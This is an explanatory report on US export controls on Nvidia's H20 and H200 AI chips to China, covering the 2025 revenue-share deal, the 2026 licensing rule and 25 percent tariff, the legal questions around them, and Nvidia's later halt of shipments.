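# Nvidia Chip Sales to China and the Reliability of US Commitments on AI

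## What the chips are and what is in question

Nvidia designs most of the chips on which AI developers train and run their models. The US government has limited sales of the strongest ones to China since October 2022. It stopped sales of the H20 chip in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 President Donald Trump agreed to sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, for 25 percent. By November 2026 Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By then the Commerce Department had also tightened its rules on AI chips bound for data centers in other countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

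What should a rival or partner conclude about the word of a government that bans a technology, sells it and then restricts it again within two years? China faces this question when it decides how far to build its AI industry on American hardware, and so do friendly countries that buy American chips. The question will also arise in any future agreement where the country ahead in AI promises the others something later, because they will judge that promise partly by how well the same government kept its earlier ones.

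### What the chips do

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia first made for computer games. Drawing a game requires doing the same simple calculation for many pixels at once. Neural networks require similar calculations, since they mostly multiply large grids of numbers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give this as the reason GPUs suit AI better than ordinary processors.

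Developers need the chips both to train AI models and to run them. Training builds a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers using a vast body of examples, which takes a great deal of computing power before anyone uses the model. Running the finished model, called inference, takes additional computing power for each question. A developer short of chips trains smaller models or takes longer to train them, and serves fewer people. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demands of large models double every 6 to 10 months.

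The shortage of these chips gives Washington something to bargain with, because buyers cannot easily go elsewhere. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that only a few companies can manufacture them and that the special memory they use is also scarce. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had a production capacity about 5.3 percent the size of Nvidia's in 2025, and Del Sozzo and colleagues quote a forecast that this will fall to 2.2 percent in 2027.

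US regulators measure a chip's computing performance by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

The 2 is there because each step contains two operations. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps a chip from scoring higher merely by using less precise numbers. The H200 performs about 990 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 990 × 8, or roughly 15,800. Memory capacity and bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the memory and the processor, also matter in practice. The table compares the H20 and H200 with the B300, a chip from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation.

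| | H20 | H200 | B300 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing performance (TPP) | about 2,370 | about 15,800 | about 56,000 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | about 270 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | about 7.7 TB/s |
| US export status for China, late 2026 | Needs a license; within the performance limits for case-by-case review | Needs a license; case-by-case review since January 2026 | Needs a license; presumption of denial |

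The memory figures are Nvidia's specifications. The H200 has almost seven times the computing performance of the H20 but only a fifth more memory bandwidth. Nvidia released the H20 in late 2023 and deliberately designed it this way to comply with the US limits of the time, which restricted processing power but not bandwidth. *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 note by the research firm Rhodium Group, calls the H20 ill-suited to training large models but ideal for inference. During inference, a model writes its answer one fragment of a word at a time and has to fetch its internal numbers from memory for each fragment, so bandwidth often limits its speed.

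Before H200 sales to China were permitted, the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one a Chinese buyer could legally get. Afterwards the ratio was 3.54, which Del Sozzo and colleagues point out is the same gap that the original 2022 rule would have left. These ratios compare theoretical peaks, and would be somewhat different for real workloads.

### Licenses and the two ways of reviewing them

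An export control is a legal limit on what a company may ship abroad, to whom and for what use. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main export control powers, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules. An exporter needs government permission, called an export license, to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country.

A license requirement can amount to anything from a formality to a ban, depending on how officials review applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on stated conditions, with no presumption either way. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 from presumption of denial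 to case-by-case review. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The B300 exceeds both limits.

The exporter must also certify that several conditions are met. Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order, and shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country. The Chinese buyer must screen customers who would use the chips remotely. The H20's performance is well within the limits, but Nvidia made it for China and has sold almost none in the United States, so the cap on shipments would allow almost no exports of it.

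The rule lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the other reviewing agencies reject an application even if the exporter meets every condition. Even so, BIS officials expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

BIS had built the limits that this rule loosened over a little more than two years. In October 2022 it required a license for chips that combined a TPP of at least 4,800 with very fast connections to other chips, which covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, nearly identical chips with slower connections. BIS tightened the test in October 2023 to cover those as well, because it had concluded that the original controls still let China buy chips that could train models almost as well as the best, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*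 from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Nvidia's next attempt at a chip it could sell to China was the H20. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how BIS also extended the restrictions from chips to the machinery and software for making them, and then to the machinery's components. In December 2024 BIS restricted 24 more types of manufacturing equipment and added 140 Chinese companies to the Entity List, its register of foreign organizations that face special export restrictions, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). The same update covered high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese firms had until then bought in massive volumes, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. A further framework in January 2025 widened the controls again. Policy changed often in these years but always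 towards tighter limits, so a Chinese buyer could guess the next step fairly well.

### Threats and promises

The chip sales put two kinds of US commitment at stake, the threat to withhold technology and the promise of continued or future access. A threat is a warning that the other side will lose something if it does not do as the speaker asks. A promise that depends on the other side's conduct is an assurance that it will keep its access or escape punishment if it complies. Either is credible to the extent that the other side believes the speaker will carry it out. Threats and assurances are connected because a threat gives the other side no reason to comply if it will be punished anyway.

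The 2022 export controls were not a threat in this sense, because Washington set no conditions for lifting them. They were meant to keep China's AI development behind, whatever China did. Rhodium Group calls controls of this kind "foundational" and separates them from "transactional" ones, which Washington imposes or lifts to get something in return. A foundational control works if the chips stay out, which takes enforcement and patience but doesn't require China to believe any particular statement. A transactional control works only if China believes it will get the chips if it agrees to US terms and won't if it refuses. Much of the difficulty with the H20 is that officials have described the controls on it as foundational at some times and transactional at others.

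Promises of access matter to a wider group of companies, developers and governments. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the White House had given it "assurances" that it would get licenses for the H20, and the company planned its sales on that basis. A Chinese developer who writes software for Nvidia's chips is counting on years of supply. So is a government like the United Arab Emirates, which has an agreement with Washington on building AI infrastructure.

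A benefit-sharing promise requires trust over a longer period. A country leading in AI pledges to give others a share of the gains later, perhaps in return for their restraint or cooperation now. The others have to decide whether to believe the pledge before any country has secured the lead, because afterwards the leader will no longer need their cooperation and will have a strong incentive to keep the gains.

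### Changing, selling and breaking

To call the chip deals a reversal, a sale or a betrayal is to make a different charge each time. The charges are easy to conflate, but they support different conclusions about what Washington will do next.

A policy changes when officials replace one general rule with another for reasons they can state. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who oversees BIS, defended the H200 decision in these terms in a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security: "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology." One version of this idea is what Rhodium Group calls a sliding scale, under which the United States permits stronger chips as Huawei's own improve. If Washington kept to such a scale, its policy would move all the time and still be predictable. (It would also reward China for building better chips, since each advance would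 loosen the controls a little further, which Rhodium counts against it.)

A policy is for sale when its terms depend on what somebody will give in return, whether money or concessions. This may not be a fault, and it is different from being unreliable, because a seller who delivers whenever the buyer meets the terms is keeping his word. But it weakens the claim that the goods were too dangerous to sell, and a buyer may reasonably treat the next refusal as the start of a negotiation.

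Nvidia designed the H20 around the export limits then in force, and it lost sales when the government stopped exports in April 2025. The government did not promise to keep those limits just by setting them, so changing them did not in itself break a promise, though a firm that relied on them was unlucky, or perhaps treated badly.

The H20's return in July 2025 is harder to classify. After trade talks with China in London that June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths", the metals whose export China had restricted. A month later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the United States had made exactly that trade. This is not clearly a broken promise, because Bessent was describing the talks to American senators, not promising Beijing anything. But US officials were by then claiming, for the first time according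 to Rhodium Group, that the ban had been a bargaining chip from the start. Either that was true, and any security case for the ban had been at least partly a pretext, or they thought of it afterwards, and their explanations are a poor guide to their motives. In both cases, people in Beijing or Abu Dhabi have reason to give the next official explanation less weight.

The end of shipments in November 2026 may not fit under any of these headings. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips and gave no reason. The Express Tribune reported that Beijing had by then restricted imports of the H200, and its account does not indicate that Washington had withdrawn the permission it sold.

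## The H20 deal: from ban to a 15 percent revenue share

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to ship the H20 to China. The same requirement applied to the MI308, a chip that Nvidia's competitor Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) had slowed down to meet the earlier export limits (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). Washington used "is-informed" letters, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). These letters let BIS notify a single company that it needs a license for a product, without having to publish a rule first.

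Officials told Nvidia they were imposing the requirement because they worried the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and said it would last indefinitely, Mobile World Live reported. A supercomputer links thousands of processors to work on one problem, so a chip with fast connections, like the H20, can be useful in one even if it is slow by itself.

Nvidia had built up a large stock of H20s, which were meant for China. It expected to record a $5.5 billion loss on chips it had already made and parts it had promised to buy. Nvidia (2025) later put the charge at $4.5 billion. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the same quarter and lost another $2.5 billion in sales because of the restriction. AMD's charge was about $800 million. Richard Windsor, an industry blogger quoted by Mobile World Live, doubted that anyone outside China would want a chip with an estimated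 14 percent of the H100's computing throughput. One customer outside China bought about $650 million worth that summer.

### The reversal and the price

In July the White House changed course and let both companies apply for licenses. This followed a trade framework in which China eased its controls on rare earths, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump's chip deal sets new pay-to-play precedent for U.S. exporters*. The idea of a payment seems to have come from the talks over those applications.

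Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump at the White House in early August. The Commerce Department began issuing H20 licenses on Friday, August 8. *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025) dates the meeting to two days earlier, while The Philadelphia Inquirer dates it to that Friday. The Financial Times was the first to report the 15 percent revenue share, that weekend.

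Trump described the bargaining to reporters on Monday, August 11. *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (Ruwitch, 2025) quotes him as saying he told Huang that Nvidia would have to "pay us as a country something" in return for the release. Trump said he first demanded 20 percent and Huang talked him down to 15. This account comes only from Trump. Nvidia's spokesperson said only that the company follows the rules the government sets, and did not confirm the figure. White House officials confirmed that the deal included AMD's MI308 on the same terms.

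At the same press conference, Trump said he might allow a weakened version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip and mentioned a figure of 30 to 50 percent. Ruwitch took this to be the government's cut of the sales. The longer quotation in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD to pay US government 15% of revenue* (2025) suggests that Trump meant how much Nvidia would have to reduce the chip's performance. Companies that had to plan around the remark had no document to consult to find out which he meant.

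### How the payment was meant to work

Each company would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from licensed sales of the chip in China. Because the payment was based on revenue, it would have taken a larger share of profit. Nvidia's gross margin across all its products was about 72 percent in the quarter before the deal. If the H20 had the same margin, the payment would have been 15/72, or about a fifth, of Nvidia's gross profit on those sales.

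Early estimates of the proceeds ran into billions of dollars. In *NVIDIA, AMD To Pay 15% Of Chinese H20 And MI308 AI Chip*, HotHardware calculated a payment of $3.45 billion, based on the about 1.5 million H20s, worth around $23 billion, that Nvidia might have sold without the ban. It also reported that the administration had not decided what to do with the money.

The Commerce Department was still working out the legal details in mid-August, Fortune (2025) reported. Jeannette Chu, a former senior policy adviser at BIS, asked whether the payment was part of the licensing process that the April letters had started or something separate. Officials did not publicly explain when the money would be due, or what would happen if a company shipped its chips and then didn't pay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nonetheless called the deal "the model and the beta test" and said it might be extended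 to other industries, according to Reason (2025).

Nvidia described the arrangement much more cautiously. In its quarterly report of August 27, two weeks after the president announced a deal, the company did not quite say that it had agreed to one. It told investors that US officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent, but that the government had not published a regulation requiring it. Nvidia also warned that any request for a share of its revenue could expose it to lawsuits, raise its costs and help competitors who had no such arrangement (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*).

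### What the companies sold, and whether they paid

By the date of that report, Nvidia held licenses for some Chinese customers but had shipped nothing under them. Colette Kress, then its chief financial officer, said H20 sales might reach $5 billion in the following quarter if the geopolitical issues eased, but she left them out of the company's forecast. Nvidia reported about $60 million in H20 revenue under the August licenses in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its February 2026 annual report. Its H20 revenue in the quarter of the ban had been more than 70 times as much.

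AMD sold more. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in early December that the company had some licenses and was prepared to pay the 15 percent if it shipped, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax* (2025). AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 revenue from China for the last quarter of 2025. It also reversed about $360 million of earlier charges because it could now sell stock it had written off.

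| | Nvidia (H20) | AMD (MI308) |
|---|---|---|
| Charge after the April 2025 restriction | $4.5 billion | about $800 million |
| Reported sales to China after the August deal | about $60 million | about $390 million |
| 15 percent of those sales | about $9 million | about $58 million |

The last row is a calculation and does not record actual payments. Nvidia mentions no payment to the government where it discusses its H20 licenses in its February 2026 annual report. In its annual report from the same month, AMD still described the 15 percent as an expectation that officials had expressed in August, for which the government had published no regulation. One or both companies may have paid, but neither recorded a payment where it told investors about the licenses.

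Even full payment would have come to less than $70 million, around 2 percent of HotHardware's estimate for Nvidia alone. By then Chinese officials were pressing companies not to buy the H20, which was a bigger obstacle than the licenses. The deal hardly mattered as a source of revenue for the US government, so the remaining questions are whether it was legal and how it affected the official case for export controls.

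### Can the government charge for an export license?

The Constitution's Export Clause reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Under the Export Control Reform Act, "no fee may be charged in connection with" the government's handling of a license application. Read literally, either provision would seem to rule out the 15 percent revenue share.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court has read the Export Clause broadly. The Court struck down a tax on bills of lading, the documents that accompany every cargo, and later struck down taxes on the insurance of export shipments. But it let the government collect ordinary income tax from a company that mainly exported, because that tax applied to all businesses alike. The 15 percent share applied only to sales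 to China, which makes it much more like the tax on bills of lading.

The government may charge exporters for a service, such as the use of a public dock, if the charge roughly matches the service they receive. A percentage of revenue doesn't fit this exception well, because an order worth ten times as much does not take BIS ten times the work to review. Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune that he could not see how anyone could call the chip payments a user fee.

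The better reply to the constitutional objection to the H20 payment is that Nvidia makes the chips in Taiwan and can send them to China without their entering the United States, so they are arguably not exported "from any State." CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* raises this point, and Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, concedes that some cases support it and that the Supreme Court has not settled the matter. The argument could well defeat the constitutional objection, but it does not affect the ban on license fees, because Nvidia needs a US license wherever the chips ship from.

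The government could argue that the fee ban did not apply because the payment was a separate bargain, unrelated to the application. One former official told Export Compliance Daily that the legal authority was "murky" even on that view. The ban's phrase "in connection with" is broad, and Trump had said publicly that the payment was his condition for the release, so the payment seems clearly connected to the application.

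Dong also objects that only Congress can tax, which would be a problem for the deal even if neither prohibition applied. The Supreme Court has distinguished fees that cover the cost of a service from charges meant to raise revenue. Agencies may charge such fees if Congress lets them. Trump described the deal as a payment to the country in return for a favor and did not mention the cost of processing licenses.

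The Tax Policy Center called the payment an export tax in effect, and observed that neither the companies nor the administration described it that way. The companies agreed to pay and could have avoided the payment by not selling chips in China, but people can avoid most taxes on transactions in the same way. The government had also stopped the sales before it named a price for allowing them. The companies' consent still matters a great deal in practice, because the firms that agreed to pay are also the ones with the most obvious right to sue.

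A plaintiff in a US federal court needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. Nvidia and AMD would probably have it. But if they won, they might lose their licenses, because the government could refuse to issue them without the money. The Congressional Research Service identifies this problem in the later H200 arrangement. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the 15 percent deal was likely unconstitutional but doubted that anyone would challenge it soon.

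Dong thinks many others could sue, including companies that compete with Nvidia in China, cloud providers that rent computing power to Chinese customers, American AI developers whose Chinese competitors would get better hardware, and buyers elsewhere who would wait longer for their chips. Dong argues that Trump would not have allowed the licenses without the payment, so anyone harmed by the licenses can trace that harm to the payment. States that tax Nvidia's profits might also be able to sue, because the payment would shrink those profits. This argument may be right for a deal that moves a lot of chips, but H20 sales were $60 million, so most of these plaintiffs would have had trouble showing an injury.

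The only lawsuit that followed came in January 2026, when two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware for records of its agreements to pay the Commerce Department (Montgomery 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). They argued that the payments were unlawful but did not ask the court to cancel them. As of March 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no court decision interpreting the ban on license fees. The legal case against the 15 percent deal looks strong, at least under the statute, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

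### The official reasons

The Trump administration's description of the H20 changed between April and August, although the chip stayed the same. In April the administration's concern was that the H20 might strengthen a Chinese supercomputer. In July it described the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. In August Trump called it "obsolete" and said that China already had the equivalent under another name, while Bessent argued that these products raised no national security concern, as Fortune reported.

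Officials can change their minds about a risk, and some of their statements conflict less than they seem to. A chip can be fourth in Nvidia's range and still be the best that a Chinese company can buy. So the ranking does not resolve the concern from April, which was about what China could build by linking many H20s together. To withdraw that concern, an official would have had to explain that the chips were less useful in a supercomputer than the government had believed, or that China could build the same machine without them. Trump's remark about an equivalent Chinese chip comes closest to such an explanation. But if it was true in August, it was probably close to true in April, when the government stopped the sales.

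The administration also had a strategic argument. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said it was better for American companies to supply China's developers, because this would reduce the pressure on China to improve its own chips. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis defended a version of this argument to The Philadelphia Inquirer, saying that Western companies had once led in telecommunications equipment but lost the global market to Huawei. The argument is hard to reconcile, however, with the claim that the H20 was obsolete. An obsolete chip would be easier for China to replace with its own, so selling it would do less to keep Chinese developers dependent. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, doubted that the sales would slow China's efforts to develop its own chips, because Beijing wanted self-sufficiency regardless of what it could buy.

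None of these reasons explains the 15 percent. Geoff Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China* (Oelofse, 2025) that either selling the H20 is a security risk, and the United States shouldn't do it, or it isn't, and there is no reason to penalize the sale. A government could also decide that the risk was small enough to tolerate, and set a charge to keep sales low or spend the proceeds on countering the harm. But nobody in the administration defended the 15 percent this way, and there was no plan for the money. Trump's explanation was that he was doing Nvidia a favor and the country should get something for it.

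The reasons may have conflicted because they came from people who disagreed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's anonymous source close to the administration attributed the reversal partly to a fight between Trump allies who wanted to cut China off from advanced technology and others who wanted American firms to sell there. I find this more plausible than a single official view that changed every few weeks, but it is not much more reassuring for a buyer, who has to guess which group will prevail next.

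### What an unwritten deal leaves to enforce

If a Chinese company had ordered H20s in August 2025 and the US government had then reversed its policy again, the company could have sought a refund only if its contract with Nvidia allowed one. It would have had no claim against the government, whose decision mattered most. Nvidia held the license, and the government had published nothing promising buyers that deliveries would continue.

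Nvidia was in a slightly better position because it held licenses. But no published text specified what it would get for the 15 percent, for how long, or whether the government could raise the rate once production had restarted. The shareholders in Delaware had to go to court to ask for the signed agreement, if one exists. A company that paid under a deal of doubtful legality could hardly expect a judge to enforce the government's side of it.

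The government also had little to enforce. Without a regulation, there was no due date and no penalty for paying late or not at all. The government could threaten to withhold the next license, but this gave it little leverage because Nvidia had almost no H20 sales left to protect. When Trump agreed to H200 sales four months later, the administration used a tariff to collect its share.

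## The H200 deal: a 25 percent tariff and the end of sales

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced on social media that the United States would let Nvidia ship the H200 to approved customers in China. The announcement followed a summit with Xi Jinping, China's president, and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, according to a November 2026 Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, a Lebanese news site. The White House had given its assurances in the H20 deal to Nvidia, but this time Trump gave an assurance to Xi. He also said that 25 percent of the sales would be "paid to" the United States.

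Like the H20 deal, this one began as a statement by the president with no legal text behind it, but officials wrote the text within six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a licensing rule on January 13, 2026, Trump signed a tariff proclamation on January 14, and both took effect on January 15. The BIS press release for the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), links it to Trump's announcement but does not mention the 25 percent. The proclamation imposes the 25 percent tariff, but it formally covers imports and does not single out China. The law firm Mayer Brown nonetheless concludes that the tariff essentially carries out what Trump posted in December (*Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026)).

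### What an exporter has to show

The H200 is well below the rule's ceiling on computing performance, a TPP of 21,000, while AMD's competing MI325X only just fits under it.

Besides not delaying American orders, an exporter must certify that making chips for China will not use up factory capacity needed for similar or better chips for American buyers. This may be hard to show because memory chips are in short supply. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that John Molenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, pointed out the worldwide shortage in a letter to the Commerce Department the day after BIS issued the rule. Each H200 carries 141 gigabytes of memory that could have gone into another processor.

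Shipments to China are capped at half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers, measured in total computing performance. For a single model this is the same as counting chips, so if Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The count of American deliveries starts when the product first went on sale, according to the law firm Covington (2026), so it includes all the H200s that Americans bought before the deal. Once American customers have moved on to newer chips, the count will hardly grow, and the cap will in effect become a fixed lifetime quota.

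The checks on buyers are mostly about who will use the chips. The exporter must confirm that no military, intelligence or weapons program will use them, on site or remotely. It must name any remote customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries, and describe how the buyer guards the building. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also certify that the buyer will not pass the weights of AI models (the numbers that training produces) to anyone the license does not cover.

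Most of this information has to come from the Chinese buyer, and BIS would struggle to verify it inside China. Mayer Brown expected the bureau to receive at least $10 million in 2026 specifically to enforce its limits on who may use advanced AI chips and for what. That seems little for a program meant to police data centers overseas. The laboratory test is easier to verify because a US laboratory independent of the seller and buyer does it, but it only confirms that the chips are what the exporter says they are.

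BIS eased its policy only for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. It still presumes denial of license applications for chips shipped to China from any other country, and for chips going to a Chinese company's data center outside China. Alibaba could therefore apply under the easier policy for a site near Shanghai but not for one in Malaysia.

### From Taiwan to China by way of the United States

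TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes the H200 for Nvidia in Taiwan. Under the January rule, an application to ship the chip directly from Taiwan to a Chinese customer would face a presumption of denial, so Nvidia has to bring it to the United States first.

When the chip arrives in the United States, Nvidia owes customs 25 percent of its declared value. If that value were $20,000, the duty would be $5,000. An independent laboratory then tests the batch. It may test only a sample, but every chip must still pass through the United States because sales to China are limited to exports from there. If Nvidia has a license for the buyer, it can then ship the chip to China, where customs officers decide whether to let it in.

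Nvidia owes the duty before it knows what they will decide. Importers can often claim a refund, called drawback, of the duty on goods they later export, but the proclamation forbids it here. Pillsbury suggests a possible way around the tariff, because US customs law lets importers bring in goods for testing duty-free if they post a bond and export the goods within a set time. Nvidia does not seem to have counted on this. In its August 2026 quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) said that any H200 shipped under the program is subject to the 25 percent tariff and that it had been unable to pass any of the cost on to its customers.

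### Why tax the chip on its way in?

A charge on each sale to China would have been simpler, but it would have faced the constitutional ban on export taxes and the statutory ban on license fees that had made the H20 payment legally doubtful. Neither ban applies to import duties. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and the administration had already used it to impose tariffs on cars.

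The tariff fixes several practical defects of the H20 deal. It has a published rate, and customs officers collect it from a known payer at a known time, so the government does not have to wait for Nvidia to send the money. It also uses a power that Congress has delegated, which partly answers the objection that only Congress can tax.

But it still looks a lot like an export tax. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, startups, research, repairs, public agencies, and most consumer and industrial uses. It also covers only two narrow ranges of performance:

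| | Computing performance (TPP) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First range | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| Second range | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

A chip with a TPP of 12,000 would qualify for case-by-case review and owe no duty. The tariff applies to only two kinds of chip, and it is probably not a coincidence that they are the two the president had just agreed to sell to China. Pillsbury concludes that, in practice, the tariff seems to apply to chips that importers intend to export to China.

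The government also can't defend the H200 tariff with its better argument for the H20 payment, that chips sent straight from Taiwan are not exported "from any State". The H200s enter the United States first, and a chip that leaves from an American laboratory is clearly exported from a State. The government would have to argue instead that the 25 percent is a duty on the import and that the later export is a separate event. A challenger would reply that Nvidia imports these chips only because the licensing rule leaves it no other way to export them.

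The government's best evidence is that the tariff is not limited to chips bound for China. Mayer Brown points out that a company that imports an H200 into the United States and then sells it to a customer in an allied country also owes the 25 percent. This makes the tariff look less like a license fee for China, but it still looks almost as much like a tax on exports, since the companies that pay it are mainly importers that re-export the chips.

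Section 232 raises another difficulty because it is meant for imports that threaten national security. The tariff exempts chips that stay in the country and applies to those about to leave. The proclamation reasons that the exempt imports help build the American technology supply chain and the others do not. That is a reason to favor the exempt imports, but it hardly explains what threat the others pose.

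American courts have usually deferred to presidents under Section 232, so the tariff is probably easier to defend in court than the 15 percent payment was. Its weakness is that it looks like an ordinary import duty only if a judge considers the rule and the proclamation separately. Nvidia is again the company best placed to ask a judge to consider them together, but it needs the licenses.

### The two deals side by side

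| | H20 deal | H200 deal |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 2025 | December 2025 |
| Legal form | Individual licenses; no published text for the payment | BIS rule for the licenses; presidential proclamation for the tariff |
| Rate | 15 percent of revenue from sales in China | 25 percent of the declared value on import |
| Chips | Nvidia H20, AMD MI308 | Nvidia H200, AMD MI325X |
| Conditions | None published | Performance ceiling, US supply, volume cap, buyer checks, testing in the United States |
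| Who in Washington can end it | BIS, by refusing licenses | BIS, by refusing licenses or changing the rule; the president can change the tariff |
| How fast | At once | At once for refusals; a new rule can take effect on the day of publication |

The H200 deal is much better documented. A Chinese company can read the conditions and judge whether it might meet them, and Nvidia can calculate what it will owe. But the deal is almost as easy to end. BIS can turn down an applicant who meets every condition, and the January rule took effect as soon as the government formally published it, so a rule reversing it could take effect just as quickly.

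Both deals allowed sales but did not require them. Nvidia could stop selling and Beijing could block the chips at the border, both without Washington's agreement.

### Licenses and sales in 2026

The government began granting H200 licenses in February 2026. Nvidia described them as covering small amounts for specific Chinese customers. Deliveries were slow to start, and in mid-July Jeffrey Kessler of BIS disclosed that H200s had begun to reach the Chinese market in very limited numbers, according to the Chinese business magazine Caixin (*英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期*, 2026). Reuters reported that Washington had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

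By then the licenses were no longer what held sales back. Nvidia told investors in August that it had shipped only a fraction of what they allowed, because the Chinese government was restricting the purchases. It had also recorded a $0.4 billion charge for H200 chips and parts that it no longer expected to sell. In the quarter that ended on July 26, its shipments of Hopper data center chips to China came to less than 1 percent of its data center revenue of $89.0 billion, or under $890 million. (Hopper is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H200 and the H20.)

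Nvidia's licensed sales of Hopper products to China then rose sharply, reaching $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Nvidia did not break the figure down by chip, but the H200 presumably accounts for nearly all of it. The total was 40 times what the company had earned from the H20 under the August 2025 licenses, but only about half of its H20 sales in the quarter when the government stopped them. It made up only about 2.2 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue for the quarter, which was $107.6 billion.

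The $2.4 billion in sales for the quarter cannot account for all the H200s sent towards China. In early November, about 600,000 of them were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). If the $2.4 billion had covered all of those, the price would have been $4,000 a chip, far below what an H200 sells for. Most of the stockpile must therefore not be included in that figure, perhaps because Nvidia had not yet recorded the revenue.

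### How much duty did the government collect?

If the declared value of the chips equaled their final selling price, the duty on $2.4 billion of sales would be:

0.25 × $2.4 billion = $600 million

This is probably close to the upper limit. US customs normally values goods at the price paid for them when sold for export to the United States. If Nvidia imports chips that it has bought from its manufacturers but not yet sold to a Chinese customer, the declared value could be closer to what the chips cost Nvidia.

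Nvidia's gross margin across all its products was about 75 percent in 2026. If the same margin applied to these chips before the duty, they cost Nvidia about a quarter of the selling price, or $600 million, and the duty on that would be:

0.25 × $600 million = $150 million

So the sales imply a duty of between $150 million and $600 million. Nvidia may have paid part of it in an earlier quarter, since the duty is due when the chips enter the United States rather than when the customer receives them. These are estimates, and neither Nvidia's filings nor its statements on the quarter give a figure for duty on chips bound for China.

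Trump had said that a quarter of the sales would go to the United States, but a 25 percent tariff does this only if the importer declares the full selling price. At the low estimate, the government got about 6 percent of the revenue, less than half the rate of the H20 deal. Nvidia could not pass the cost on, so the duty would have taken between a twelfth and a third of its gross profit on the chips.

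Even the low estimate is more than twice the roughly $67 million that Nvidia and AMD would have owed on their reported sales under the H20 deal. So the H200 deal did bring in some money, though a negligible amount relative to the federal budget.

### Nvidia stops shipping

Huang resigned as chief executive in the second week of November 2026. On November 17, interim chief executive Colette Kress told investors on an earnings call that Nvidia's forecast included no licensed Hopper products for China. She said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

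Of these statements, only the one about the halt in shipments was new, though news reports, including *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026), tended to run them together. Nvidia had assumed no revenue from data center computing chips in China in its forecasts of February, May and August 2026, yet it sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter that the August forecast covered. It had left China out because it could not predict sales there, so investors could not infer from the forecasts that sales would be zero. They learned from Kress's statement about shipments that sales had actually stopped.

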